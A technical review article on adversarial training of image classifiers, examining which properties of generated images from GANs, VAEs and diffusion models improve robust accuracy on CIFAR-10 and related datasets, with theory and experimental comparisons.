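# Which generator properties make synthetic images useful for adversarially robust training

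## Adversarial training and the generated images added to it

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An attacker with access to the network can compute adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes that a person would hardly notice but that can make the network give a wrong answer. The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images to which the training program has added such perturbations. This training needs more images than the usual datasets contain, so since 2021 researchers have often added images from a generative model, a network that produces new pictures resembling the ones it learned from. How much these pictures help depends heavily on the generator and on how its samples are prepared.

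Most of the evidence comes from one small dataset, CIFAR-10. It has 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, trained a standard network on it without any defence. The network's clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it classified correctly, was 74.5%. Accuracy fell to 0.2% under an attack that changed each colour value by at most about 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

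That limit on the attacker is the perturbation budget, written ε. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some experiments use the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with a budget of 128/255 or 0.5. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, usually given to classifiers at 224×224 pixels, and its usual budget is 4/255.

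### The training objective

Adversarial training in its standard form, which Madry and colleagues proposed in 2018, solves a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image and y its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution D. In practice, the expectation is an average over the training set. The classifier f has parameters θ, and S is the set of all perturbations δ within the budget ε. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most increases the current classifier's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts θ to reduce the loss under that perturbation.

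No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training programs approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The program starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats the following step:

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The program moves each value by the step size η in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection then cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255. Without the projection, these could add up to a change of 20/255, which would exceed the budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*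 that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Many recent classifiers are trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. TRADES adds a penalty for any change in the prediction under attack to the ordinary loss on the clean image, and the weight of that penalty sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The classifiers are mostly WideResNets, abbreviated as WRN followed by depth and width. For example, WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the basic width.

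### How robust the best classifiers are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right when someone attacks them within the budget. A measured value is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed on more images. The standard measure is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, which the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to rank models. Figures from different attacks are not directly comparable. Bartoldson and colleagues note that robust accuracy is about one point higher under a plain PGD attack than under AutoAttack.

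*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust model reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with an average of 53.44% across all 98. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, while the best classifiers without adversarial training reach 99.5%.

The last step to that record came from changing a model after training, not from better training images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) started with the previous leader, which Bartoldson and colleagues had trained on 300 million generated images and which stood at 73.71%. It then replaced the model's internal features with their training-set averages wherever they were already close to those averages. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of a neighbouring field, still calls the model by Bartoldson and colleagues the empirical state of the art.

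Two newer papers report similar or higher robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% after replacing the last layer of the same model. However, it uses a separate evaluation protocol, under which the unmodified model scores 74.1%, about 0.4 points above its RobustBench score. Stalder and colleagues reach 74.32% by adding random noise and a smoothing filter in front of the classifier, but 73.00% when tested with a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences. They also train on diffusion-generated images. A robust accuracy of 66% on CIFAR-10, a record in its category in 2021, is therefore about nine points below today's best.

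Accuracy on attacked images may not rise much further. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted a ceiling near 90%. In their small trial, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some no longer looked like the class on their label.

### Why robust training needs more images

A robust classifier has to correctly label every image within the perturbation budget around each original, whereas an ordinary classifier only has to label the original. In a 32×32 colour image, an attacker can change 3,072 values. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier theory in which the number of images needed for robustness grows polynomially with the number of input dimensions.

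A shortage of training images limits robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model of the time reached 57.14% robust accuracy when trained on the 50,000 original images alone, and the same model reached 65.87% when real photographs from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images were added. That collection has since been withdrawn because it contained offensive images, which gave researchers a second reason to look for a substitute.

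The shortage also shows up during training as robust overfitting. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes how the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady while robust accuracy on the test set gets worse. Rice and colleagues (2020) found that stopping training early, which avoids this decline without adding new images, recovered about as much robustness as the TRADES loss had added.

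The usual way to enlarge a small dataset is to alter its images. Random flips and crops are standard in adversarial training, but stronger alterations, such as cutting out patches or blending two pictures, had mostly failed to help when Gowal and colleagues wrote. They argued that an altered image stays too close to its original to add much. A generator can produce pictures that are not versions of any one training image. Zekai Wang and colleagues published a recipe in 2023 for training on large numbers of images from diffusion models, which Huang and colleagues consider arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

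### Three kinds of generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and estimates which are which. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and changing the generator so that those estimates get worse. Afterwards the generator alone is enough, and it needs a single pass per image, so sampling is cheap. The weak point is variety: a generator can fool the discriminator with a narrow range of convincing pictures and leave out whole kinds of image that the training set contains. StyleGAN2 and BigGAN are the GANs that Gowal and colleagues tested. (The word "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest and has nothing to do with attacks on classifiers.)

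A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and reconstruct images. An encoder maps each image to a region in a space of short codes, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that region. The training loss penalises poor reconstructions and pushes the codes towards a simple known distribution, usually a Gaussian. Drawing a code from this distribution and decoding it produces a new image. Because the loss counts every training image, training encourages the VAE to cover all of them, but simple versions tend to produce blurred images. The Very Deep VAE (VDVAE), which Gowal and colleagues included in their comparison, stacks many layers of codes to recover detail.

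A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the network receives a real image with a known amount of random noise added and learns to estimate the clean image or, equivalently, the noise. Sampling starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, leaving less noise after each step. Training does not require balancing the network against an opposing one, and every training image contributes to the loss. Sampling is slow, however, because each image takes many passes through the network.

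The number of sampling steps also affects image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the steps in EDM, a diffusion model from 2022, and measured how far the generated images were from real ones using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. Five steps gave an FID of 35.54, ten steps 2.48 and twenty steps 1.82. "The generator" in such a comparison therefore means a trained network together with its sampling settings. Gowal and colleagues got their best result with images from DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020. Diffusion samples have generally helped robustness most.

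### From generator to robust classifier

The experiments differ in detail but follow one procedure.

1. Train the generator on the original training set and nothing else. For CIFAR-10 that means 50,000 images.
2. Draw a large number of samples and store them. Experiments have used from one million up to hundreds of millions.
3. Give each sample a label. Either the generator produces an image for a requested class, or an ordinary classifier, trained on the same real images, supplies a pseudo-label.
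4. Filter the samples, if at all, by a score for each image.
5. Mix generated and real images in a chosen proportion.
6. Train the robust classifier on the mixture, attacking the images of both kinds.
7. Attack the finished classifier on real test images and record its robust accuracy.

Restricting the generator to the original training set keeps the comparison fair. If it had learned from other photographs, any improvement might come from those, and the result would have to be grouped with results from models that use extra real data.

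Steps 5 and 6 come together in a single loss. Gowal and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_{\text{NR}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training on the real training set. The second is adversarial training on images drawn from the generator's distribution, D̂, and labeled by the non-robust classifier f_NR. The weight α is the share given to real data, so training uses only real images at α = 1 and only generated images at α = 0. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) use a loss of the same form in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*. They write the share as γ and choose its value by trying several.

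The share of real images usually means their proportion in each training batch, not in the combined dataset. If half of each batch is real, and there are 50,000 real images and one million generated ones to draw from, each real image appears twenty times as often as each generated one. Adding more generated images at the same share makes each one appear less often but doesn't change how often the real images appear.

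### Two ways to score a generator

The robustness gain, which is robust accuracy with the generated images minus robust accuracy without them, matters most to someone training a classifier. Sehwag and colleagues report gains of up to 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 in the L-infinity norm. Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10%, 8.96 points above the earlier record of 57.14% without extra data. A difference from an earlier record measures the effect of the images less precisely than a robustness gain does, because other parts of the training may also have changed. A controlled comparison keeps the classifier, the loss and the attack the same.

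Transferred robust accuracy leaves the real images out of training altogether. The classifier learns from generated images only and then faces attacked real ones. Sehwag and colleagues analyse this case with a related quantity, the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. They show that its value on real data is at least

(value on the generated training samples) − (generalisation penalty) − (distribution-shift penalty).

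The generalisation penalty arises because the classifier is trained on a finite number of samples, so a larger set can reduce it. Drawing more samples from the same generator does not remove the distribution-shift penalty, which comes from differences between generated and real images.

Generated images can be useful when added to real ones but a poor replacement for them. Gowal and colleagues tested a very crude generator. For each class, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples, which were extremely blurry. Adding these samples to the training of a WRN-28-10 raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points at the best setting, where 80% of each batch was real images. Every share of real images they tried between 50% and 90% brought some improvement, but robust accuracy dropped when the share was below 50%.

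The opposite case would arise with a generator that memorised the training set and returned exact, correctly labelled copies of it. A classifier trained on enough of these copies would be as robust as one trained on the originals, so the transferred robust accuracy would look respectable. Adding the copies to the original training set would give no robustness gain, because it already contains those images.

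## What generated images must supply for robustness to improve

The blurred Gaussian samples that Gowal and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 come from about the simplest generator possible, and they still improved robustness. The procedure needs no neural network to make the images:

1. Take the 5,000 training images of one class, each a list of 3,072 colour values, and use principal component analysis to find the 200 directions in which they vary most.
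2. Describe each image by its 200 coordinates along those directions, and compute the mean and covariance of the coordinates.
3. Draw new coordinates from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance, convert them back into colour values, and clip any value outside the valid range.

An ordinary classifier with 95.68% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set then labelled the samples. The samples have an FID of 117.62, compared with 3.15 for images from DDPM.

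Robust accuracy rose from 54.44% to 55.37% at the best share of real data. This is a small gain, since ten training runs without generated images varied by ±0.39 points. But the generated images helped at a wide range of shares, so the gain is unlikely to be due to a lucky run.

It is also unclear whether the Gaussian samples were filtered. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, reports the same gain and the same FID. It describes drawing 5 million samples from each generator and keeping the 100,000 per class that a classifier scored highest, whereas the later paper says the Gaussian samples were not filtered. If the earlier description is right, a classifier had already removed the least class-like images.

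Even a gain of this size was unexpected, because the generator was trained on only the 50,000 images that the classifier already had, and its output does not look like a photograph of anything. Many researchers also believed that generated images lacked the variety to train good classifiers. Yet the gain was about as large as the one from TRADES, or from averaging a model's weights during training. Gowal and colleagues proposed that extra images help when they are diverse and do not duplicate the training set, and then asked what a generator must supply in theory.

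### Four conditions

Their theory compares two training problems. In the ideal problem, images come from the true distribution D and a perfect labeller f* supplies the labels:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq f^{*}(x)\big]\Big]$$

In the problem that someone can actually solve, images come from the generator's distribution D̂ and labels from the ordinary classifier f_NR:

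$$\hat\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq f_{\text{NR}}(x)\big]\Big]$$

The indicator **1** is one when the classifier gives the wrong label and zero otherwise, so each expectation is the share of images on which an attacker can succeed. Let 𝒳 be the set of realistic images, those that D can produce. For any set of images W, let μ(W) be the probability that D produces an image in W, and μ̂(W) the probability that the generator does. The theory assumes that no realistic image lies within the perturbation budget of a realistic image from another class.

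The four conditions are:

1. Accurate labels: $f_{\text{NR}}(x)=f^{*}(x)$ for every x in 𝒳. The labeller makes no mistakes on realistic images, though it may make them elsewhere.
2. Matching distribution: $\hat\mu(W)=\mu(W)$ for every measurable W ⊆ 𝒳. The generator produces each kind of realistic image exactly as often as it occurs.
3. No adversarial samples: $\hat\mu\big(\{x+\delta : x\in\mathcal{X},\,\delta\in\mathcal{S},\,f_{\text{NR}}(x+\delta)\neq f_{\text{NR}}(x)\}\big)=0$. The generator never produces a slightly perturbed realistic image that the labeller gets wrong.
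4. Coverage: $\hat\mu(W)>0$ for every non-empty open W ⊆ 𝒳. Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing, however small.

For a classifier of limited capacity, accurate labels and a matching distribution are together sufficient, because if D̂ assigns the same probabilities as D, and f_NR gives the same labels as f*, the two formulas above are identical and so have the same solutions. A limited classifier cannot classify every image correctly, but the trade-offs between errors are the same in both problems.

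If the classifier has unlimited capacity, so that it can represent any function, the distribution no longer has to match. Accurate labels, no adversarial samples and coverage are enough. The first step of the proof is that no sample near a realistic image has a conflicting label, so the classifier can fit every label under every permitted perturbation and reduce the solvable problem's loss to zero. If this classifier still failed under attack on some region of realistic images, the loss would be above zero, because coverage means that the generator sometimes produces images from that region, and their labels are correct. There is therefore no such region. How often the generator produces images from a region does not matter, because the classifier does not have to accept errors in one region to avoid them in another.

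The first step of this proof requires a slightly stronger condition than the one given. Two samples with different labels might differ only by 12/255 in one colour value. They are farther apart than a budget of 8/255, but the image halfway between them is within 6/255 of both, so the classifier would have to give it both labels. The step works if samples with different labels are always more than twice the budget apart.

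Gowal and colleagues use this distinction to explain the Gaussian result. A classifier with spare capacity can learn from the few useful samples without being harmed by the rest. A classifier with limited capacity uses it up on images that will never occur in a test, so they expected robust accuracy to fall once Gaussian samples made up more than half of each batch.

### Tests with a known "true" distribution

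Researchers can't draw unlimited photographs from the true distribution or check these conditions against it, so Gowal and colleagues used a BigGAN's distribution in its place. They trained classifiers on a mixture of BigGAN images and Gaussian samples, then attacked them on 10,000 unseen BigGAN images.

One test varied the share of Gaussian samples in the training data. As that share fell, the training distribution came closer to the "true" one, and classifiers could reach near-zero error under attack whatever their capacity.

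In another test, the researchers kept the Gaussian share at 99% and drew the remaining 1% from BigGAN images, varying the number of classes from zero to ten. Adding classes increased coverage while the overall distribution stayed far from the true one. Larger networks benefited much more. With all ten classes, the large WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than the small ResNet-18. The researchers concluded that generator quality matters less as classifiers grow, provided coverage is sufficient.

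That gap would probably be a different size on photographs, because BigGAN images are unusually easy to classify robustly. A WRN-28-10 trained only on BigGAN images reached about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images, but 43.34% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Adding whole classes is also a coarse way to vary coverage, since a generator can produce all ten classes and still miss many kinds of image within each.

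Results on real test images only partly support the conclusion. With 100 million DDPM images and longer training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 7.9 points for ResNet-18 and by 9.0 for WRN-70-16. The theory predicts such a small difference between the two networks when the generator is close to the real distribution. On ImageNet, 5 million DDPM images raised a ResNet-50 from 42.57% to 42.75% and the larger ResNet-152 from 44.44% to 45.30%, which the researchers consider consistent with their theory. However, after half as much training, the ResNet-152 had gained 2.27 points, so training length affected the gain more than the choice of network did.

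### Why the conditions cannot rank generators

The conditions guarantee a classifier as robust as one trained on the entire true distribution. But to be useful, generated images only need to make a classifier more robust than 50,000 real images would alone. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for a robustness gain. Gowal and colleagues, for example, still found gains with a labeller far less accurate than their usual one.

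The Gaussian samples do not strictly satisfy the coverage condition. Apart from the effect of clipping, every sample of a class lies in a 200-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space, and real photographs almost never fall exactly in that slice. Coverage was also poor by a rough measure. When the researchers matched each of 10,000 Gaussian samples to the most similar test image, the matches covered only 12% of the test set, compared with 52% for 10,000 real training images.

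Coverage is also a yes-or-no condition that ignores how many samples are needed. A program that picks every colour value at random gives each possible 32×32 image a chance of about 1 in 10^7398. Because that chance is above zero, random noise satisfies the condition, although no one could draw enough of it to see one realistic image. The heading for this argument was "Randomness is Enough" in the earlier paper and "Randomness might be enough" in the later one. Rebuffi and colleagues acknowledged that a good classifier remains possible with incomplete coverage and that its accuracy falls quickly as coverage drops, but they gave no rate.

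These conditions don't help in choosing between StyleGAN2 and DDPM, because neither generator matches the real distribution exactly and the propositions don't quantify the harm from a given mismatch. For that, Gowal and colleagues refer to a separate bound based on the Wasserstein distance between generated and real images. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives a bound for ordinary training with very few real images, which becomes tighter as synthetic samples move closer to real ones and as the model's predictions become more stable around both. This bound also favors realistic samples, but it applies to clean test error and does not predict robust accuracy.

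Today's classifiers belong to the limited case. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, training the 74% model took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, and under the fitted scaling law, reaching the ceiling near 90% would take around 10^30, roughly a billion times as many. Until classifiers come much closer to that ceiling, a generator's closeness to the real distribution should matter more than coverage alone.

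### Errors from labels and errors from images

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, calculate how much an imperfect generator reduces robustness in a setting simple enough for exact results. An image is a list of numbers x, and its label depends on x through a linear or logistic model with true parameters θ₀. The attacker can change x by at most ε in L2 distance. A model with parameters θ̂₀, fitted to n₁ real images without attacks, labels n₂ generated images.

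Let θ_ε be the most robust parameters possible and θ̃ the parameters that adversarial training finds on the combined set. For large n₁, the difference between them is approximately

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\tilde\theta\;\approx\;\underbrace{\frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}\tilde\Sigma_\varepsilon\,(\hat\theta_0-\theta_0)}_{\text{from the labels}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{n_1+n_2}\,\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}\sum_{\text{all images}}\nabla l_\varepsilon(x,y,\theta_\varepsilon)}_{\text{from the images}}$$

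Here l_ε is the loss under attack, and Σ_ε measures how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. The matrix Σ̃_ε measures how strongly the labeller's errors affect the training gradient. In the second term, y is the label that the true model would give, so only flaws in the images and the finite number of samples contribute to it. The added risk under attack consists of a part due to the labels (the first term), a part due to the generator (the second), and a cross term.

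The effect of labelling error explains why generated images help robust training more than ordinary training. Without an attack, the two matrices cancel except for a sign, so with many generated images the new model ends up with the same error as the labeller and gains nothing. Under attack, the labeller's error has less influence on the result.

Robust training also needs information that ordinary training can do without. If the images follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, the best model without attacks is θ₀, whatever Σ is. The most robust model is

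$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda_\varepsilon\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0,\qquad \lambda_\varepsilon>0,$$

which depends on how the values in an image vary together. Images can reveal this even without correct labels. The same reasoning suggests one way in which blurred samples could help, since a Gaussian fit preserves means and covariances and little else. A neural network uses much more than covariances, so this could explain only part of the gain.

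A generator trained on the same images as the classifier can still help if it uses knowledge that standard adversarial training cannot. Xing and colleagues give an example where the covariance matrix is known to be sparse, meaning that most of its entries are close to zero. A generator can build in this sparsity, and the classifier then benefits from it by training on the generated samples. In this example, the error from the generator becomes negligible next to the error from the labels. The design of an image generator may supply knowledge about images in a similar way, although the theorem does not cover neural networks.

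When a model trains on n₁ real and n₂ generated images, two parts of the error depend on the generated images. Variance, which comes from having finitely many samples, shrinks in proportion to 1/(n₁+n₂). Squared bias, which comes from differences between generated and real images, grows in proportion to (n₂/(n₁+n₂))². A perfect generator adds no bias, so more samples always help. Images from a poor generator help in small numbers, when they reduce variance by more than they increase squared bias, but hurt in large numbers.

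Giving each generated image less weight changes this. If the weight is always set to its best value, more samples reduce the risk even when the generator is poor. The Gaussian experiment fits this prediction. With 50,000 real images, one million Gaussian samples and a real-data share of 80%, each sample counts as one eightieth of a real image, so together they count as 12,500 real images. Robust accuracy rose at this weight and fell when the samples were weighted much more heavily.

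Xing and colleagues also tested the idea by training a network to tell airplanes from cars with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. Half of the extra images were more unlabelled airplanes and cars, which stood in for the output of a perfect generator. The other half came from the remaining eight classes and stood in for the output of a poor one. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. In the middle column, an algorithm adjusts the weight of the extra images early in training by comparing their losses with those of the labelled images.

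| Extra images | Same weight as labelled images | Weight adjusted during training | Best fixed weight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 78.47 | 78.70 | 78.68 |
| 2,000 | 76.12 | 79.42 | 79.57 |
| 4,000 | 81.70 | 84.07 | 84.29 |
| 18,000 | 86.22 | 87.65 | 87.54 |

Lower weights helped whenever there were at least 2,000 extra images. The dip at equal weight from 200 to 2,000 images resembles the predicted harm from a poor generator, but the standard error at 2,000 is 1.68 points, so the dip could be due to chance. All the images were real photographs, so the test shows the effect of wrong content, not of flaws typical of generated images.

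Except in the sparse example, the theory assumes that the generator is independent of the real training images, but in practice people train the generator on those same images. The theorem also allows a biased generator to contribute only a limited number of samples. Its results are most useful for judging the direction of an effect, such as the benefit of giving a poor generator less weight, and do not predict how many points robustness will gain.

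### Whether real images are the best target

Under the four conditions, a generator that reproduces the real distribution is ideal. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, describe a setting in which a different distribution is better. They assume two classes whose images scatter equally around the means μ and −μ, and a generator whose classes scatter in the same way around μ̃ and −μ̃. A linear classifier learns from real and generated samples together. With enough generated samples, clean error is lowest when μ̃ = cμ for a positive number c. Robust error under an L-infinity attack is lowest when

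$$\tilde\mu=c\,(\mu-\varepsilon\mathbf{1}),$$

where **1** is a list of ones. Error falls further as c grows and the generated classes move apart.

Suppose an image has only two values, with μ = (3, 1) and ε = 0.5. The best generated means for robustness then point along (2.5, 0.5). The second value separates the classes only weakly, and an attacker can remove half of its contribution, so it should account for a smaller share of the difference between classes in generated images than in real ones. Because well-separated classes help robustness, Ouyang and colleagues designed a diffusion sampler that pushes generated images apart.

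Their result is consistent with the proposition about matching distributions, because their linear classifier never trains on attacked images. It only averages the samples, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, so the correction for the attacker that adversarial training would otherwise make has to come from the generated distribution. When the training program attacks every image, there is much less reason to shift the means. Well-separated classes may still help, because an imperfect labeller makes fewer mistakes on them.

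## Choosing between GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models

In 2021 two groups compared generators by how much their images improved robust accuracy, and a diffusion model came first in both comparisons. Its lead over the best GAN ranged from 8.1 points on CIFAR-10 in one comparison to 0.2 points on ImageNet. StyleGAN's images helped in one comparison but not in the other.

### Four generators on CIFAR-10

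Gowal and colleagues drew one million images, 100,000 per class, from each of VDVAE, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and DDPM. They added each set separately to the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES for the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10. For each generator, they tried a range of real-data shares and kept the best share. For each setting, they trained two classifiers and kept the one that did better on 1,024 validation images. The baseline is the same 54.44% (±0.39) as for the Gaussian samples.

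| Generator | Type | Robust accuracy | Robustness gain (points) | Largest gain in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VDVAE | autoencoder | 55.51% | 1.07 | none |
| BigGAN | GAN | 55.99% | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 58.17% | 3.73 | 3.45 |
| DDPM | diffusion | 60.73% | 6.29 | 2.05 |

DDPM beat StyleGAN2 by 2.56 points, more than six times the spread between baseline runs. The order of the two weakest generators is less certain, because VDVAE images did only 0.14 points better than the blurred Gaussian samples, and choosing the best of several shares slightly inflates every gain. Rebuffi and colleagues called the VDVAE and BigGAN gains significant, but in their later paper they used that word only for StyleGAN2 and DDPM.

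StyleGAN2 images raised clean accuracy the most. The last column shows the best clean accuracy at any share of synthetic images, so its figures may come from different classifiers than the robust accuracies beside them. Still, the case for diffusion models is weaker if accuracy on unmodified images is the main concern.

### One GAN and one diffusion model on three datasets

Sehwag and colleagues compared a GAN with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, which they sorted into four classes by whether the person was smiling and male. They used CelebA and ImageNet at 64×64 pixels. The classifier was a WRN-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and the much smaller ResNet-18 for the other two datasets. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

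| Dataset and budget | Real images | No added images | GAN images | Diffusion images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50,000 | 53.1 | 52.5 (StyleGAN) | 60.6 |
| CelebA, 8/255 | 120,000 | 60.2 | 63.1 (StyleFormer) | 63.4 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 1.2 million | 28.1 | 28.2 (BigGAN) | 28.4 |

The advantage of diffusion is large only on CIFAR-10. Part of it comes from selection, because Sehwag and colleagues chose these 10 million DDPM images from 15 million by scoring their closeness to real photographs. With 10 million randomly chosen DDPM images, robust accuracy was 60.3%. Sehwag and colleagues give no run-to-run spread for these results, and differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points are smaller than the spread that Gowal and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

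On ImageNet, images from any generator would probably have added little. The dataset already has 1.2 million photographs, and Sehwag and colleagues added fewer generated images than that, either one million from BigGAN or 400,000 from the diffusion model. The ResNet-18 also classified only about 55% of unmodified images correctly, which suggests that the network was too small to benefit from more data.

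The CelebA result is stronger evidence against a general advantage for diffusion. GAN images raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points, so the classifier could benefit from more images, but diffusion images raised it by only 0.3 points more than that. This comparison is also the best controlled of the three, because each generator supplied one million unlabelled images and a single classifier labelled both sets. The GAN, StyleFormer, was a transformer-based design from 2021, newer than the StyleGAN in the CIFAR-10 comparison. Portraits also vary less than the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, so a GAN may miss less of their variety, but neither group tested this.

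### Why the StyleGAN results differ

StyleGAN images raised robust accuracy by 3.73 points in the experiment by Gowal and colleagues but lowered it by 0.6 points in the one by Sehwag and colleagues. A general weakness in the second group's training is unlikely to explain this 4.3-point difference, because the two groups reached nearly the same robust accuracy with DDPM images, 60.73% and 60.6%. On a different dataset, AFHQ, which has 15,000 photographs of animal faces, Sehwag and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 84.3% to 86.5% at 8/255 by adding 300,000 StyleGAN images.

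The baseline may account for part of the difference. Sehwag and colleagues list 84.9% clean and 53.1% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 classifier without added images. They cite the same figures elsewhere for the WRN-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES in 2019, but the loss they give for their own training is the simpler cross-entropy on attacked images. If the baseline is the published TRADES model, the 0.6-point drop reflects a change of training method as well as the added images. On CelebA, TRADES gave 61.2% without generated images, one point more than cross-entropy. A similar difference on CIFAR-10 would turn the small drop with StyleGAN images into a small gain, but not one of 3.73 points.

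The real-data share is another possible explanation. Sehwag and colleagues tried ten values with DDPM images, found that 0.4 worked best, and used it in their experiments. Gowal and colleagues tuned the share for each generator and found that the best value differed between them. A share chosen for DDPM could therefore have given StyleGAN images too much weight. Sehwag and colleagues report no run with StyleGAN images at other shares, so the size of this effect is unknown.

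Weight averaging might also matter. Gowal and colleagues tested a running average of the network's weights and stopped training early, when validation accuracy was highest. Sehwag and colleagues mention neither technique. Rebuffi and colleagues found that, without weight averaging, DDPM images prevented robust overfitting but BigGAN and VDVAE images did not. If StyleGAN images don't prevent it either, a classifier trained on them to the end without weight averaging would have lost some robustness. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Rebuffi and colleagues did not include StyleGAN in that test.

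Labels are a less likely cause. Sehwag and colleagues specified the class of each StyleGAN image they generated, while a classifier with 99.0% test accuracy labelled the DDPM images. Gowal and colleagues do not say how they labelled their StyleGAN2 images, but they tested the effect of poor labels on DDPM images. A labeller with 74.47% accuracy led to 58.15% robust accuracy, 2.58 points below the result with their usual labeller. If StyleGAN images respond similarly, even one wrong label in four would not explain a difference of 4.3 points.

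The number of images does not explain it either, since Sehwag and colleagues used ten times as many StyleGAN images as Gowal and colleagues did. The two groups cite different StyleGAN papers, so they may have used different versions of the generator. A direct test would be to train the same classifier separately on each set of StyleGAN images, using the same loss and tuning the share of real data for each set.

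### Proposed reasons for the diffusion advantage

Gowal and colleagues attribute DDPM's success to greater variety and better coverage of real images. To measure these, they took 10,000 images each from the generator, the training set and the test set, and represented each image by its features in the Inception network, a standard image classifier. They then found each generated image's nearest neighbour among all the other images. With an ideal generator, these neighbours would be split equally between generated, training and test images. They measured coverage as they had for the Gaussian samples, by the share of test images that were the nearest neighbour of at least one generated image.

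| Generator | Nearest neighbour is generated | Nearest neighbour is a training image | Nearest neighbour is a test image | Test set covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VDVAE | 75.89% | 11.97% | 12.14% | 33.76% |
| BigGAN | 70.22% | 14.97% | 14.81% | 39.06% |
| StyleGAN2 | 44.65% | 28.13% | 27.22% | 48.29% |
| DDPM | 41.54% | 29.29% | 29.17% | 49.10% |

The generators rank in the same order by coverage as by robust accuracy, but the gaps between them differ in size. From BigGAN to StyleGAN2, coverage rises by 9.2 points and robust accuracy by 2.2. From StyleGAN2 to DDPM, coverage rises by only 0.8 points, while robust accuracy rises by 2.6. Coverage can therefore help explain why BigGAN and VDVAE did poorly, but it explains little of the difference between the best GAN and the diffusion model.

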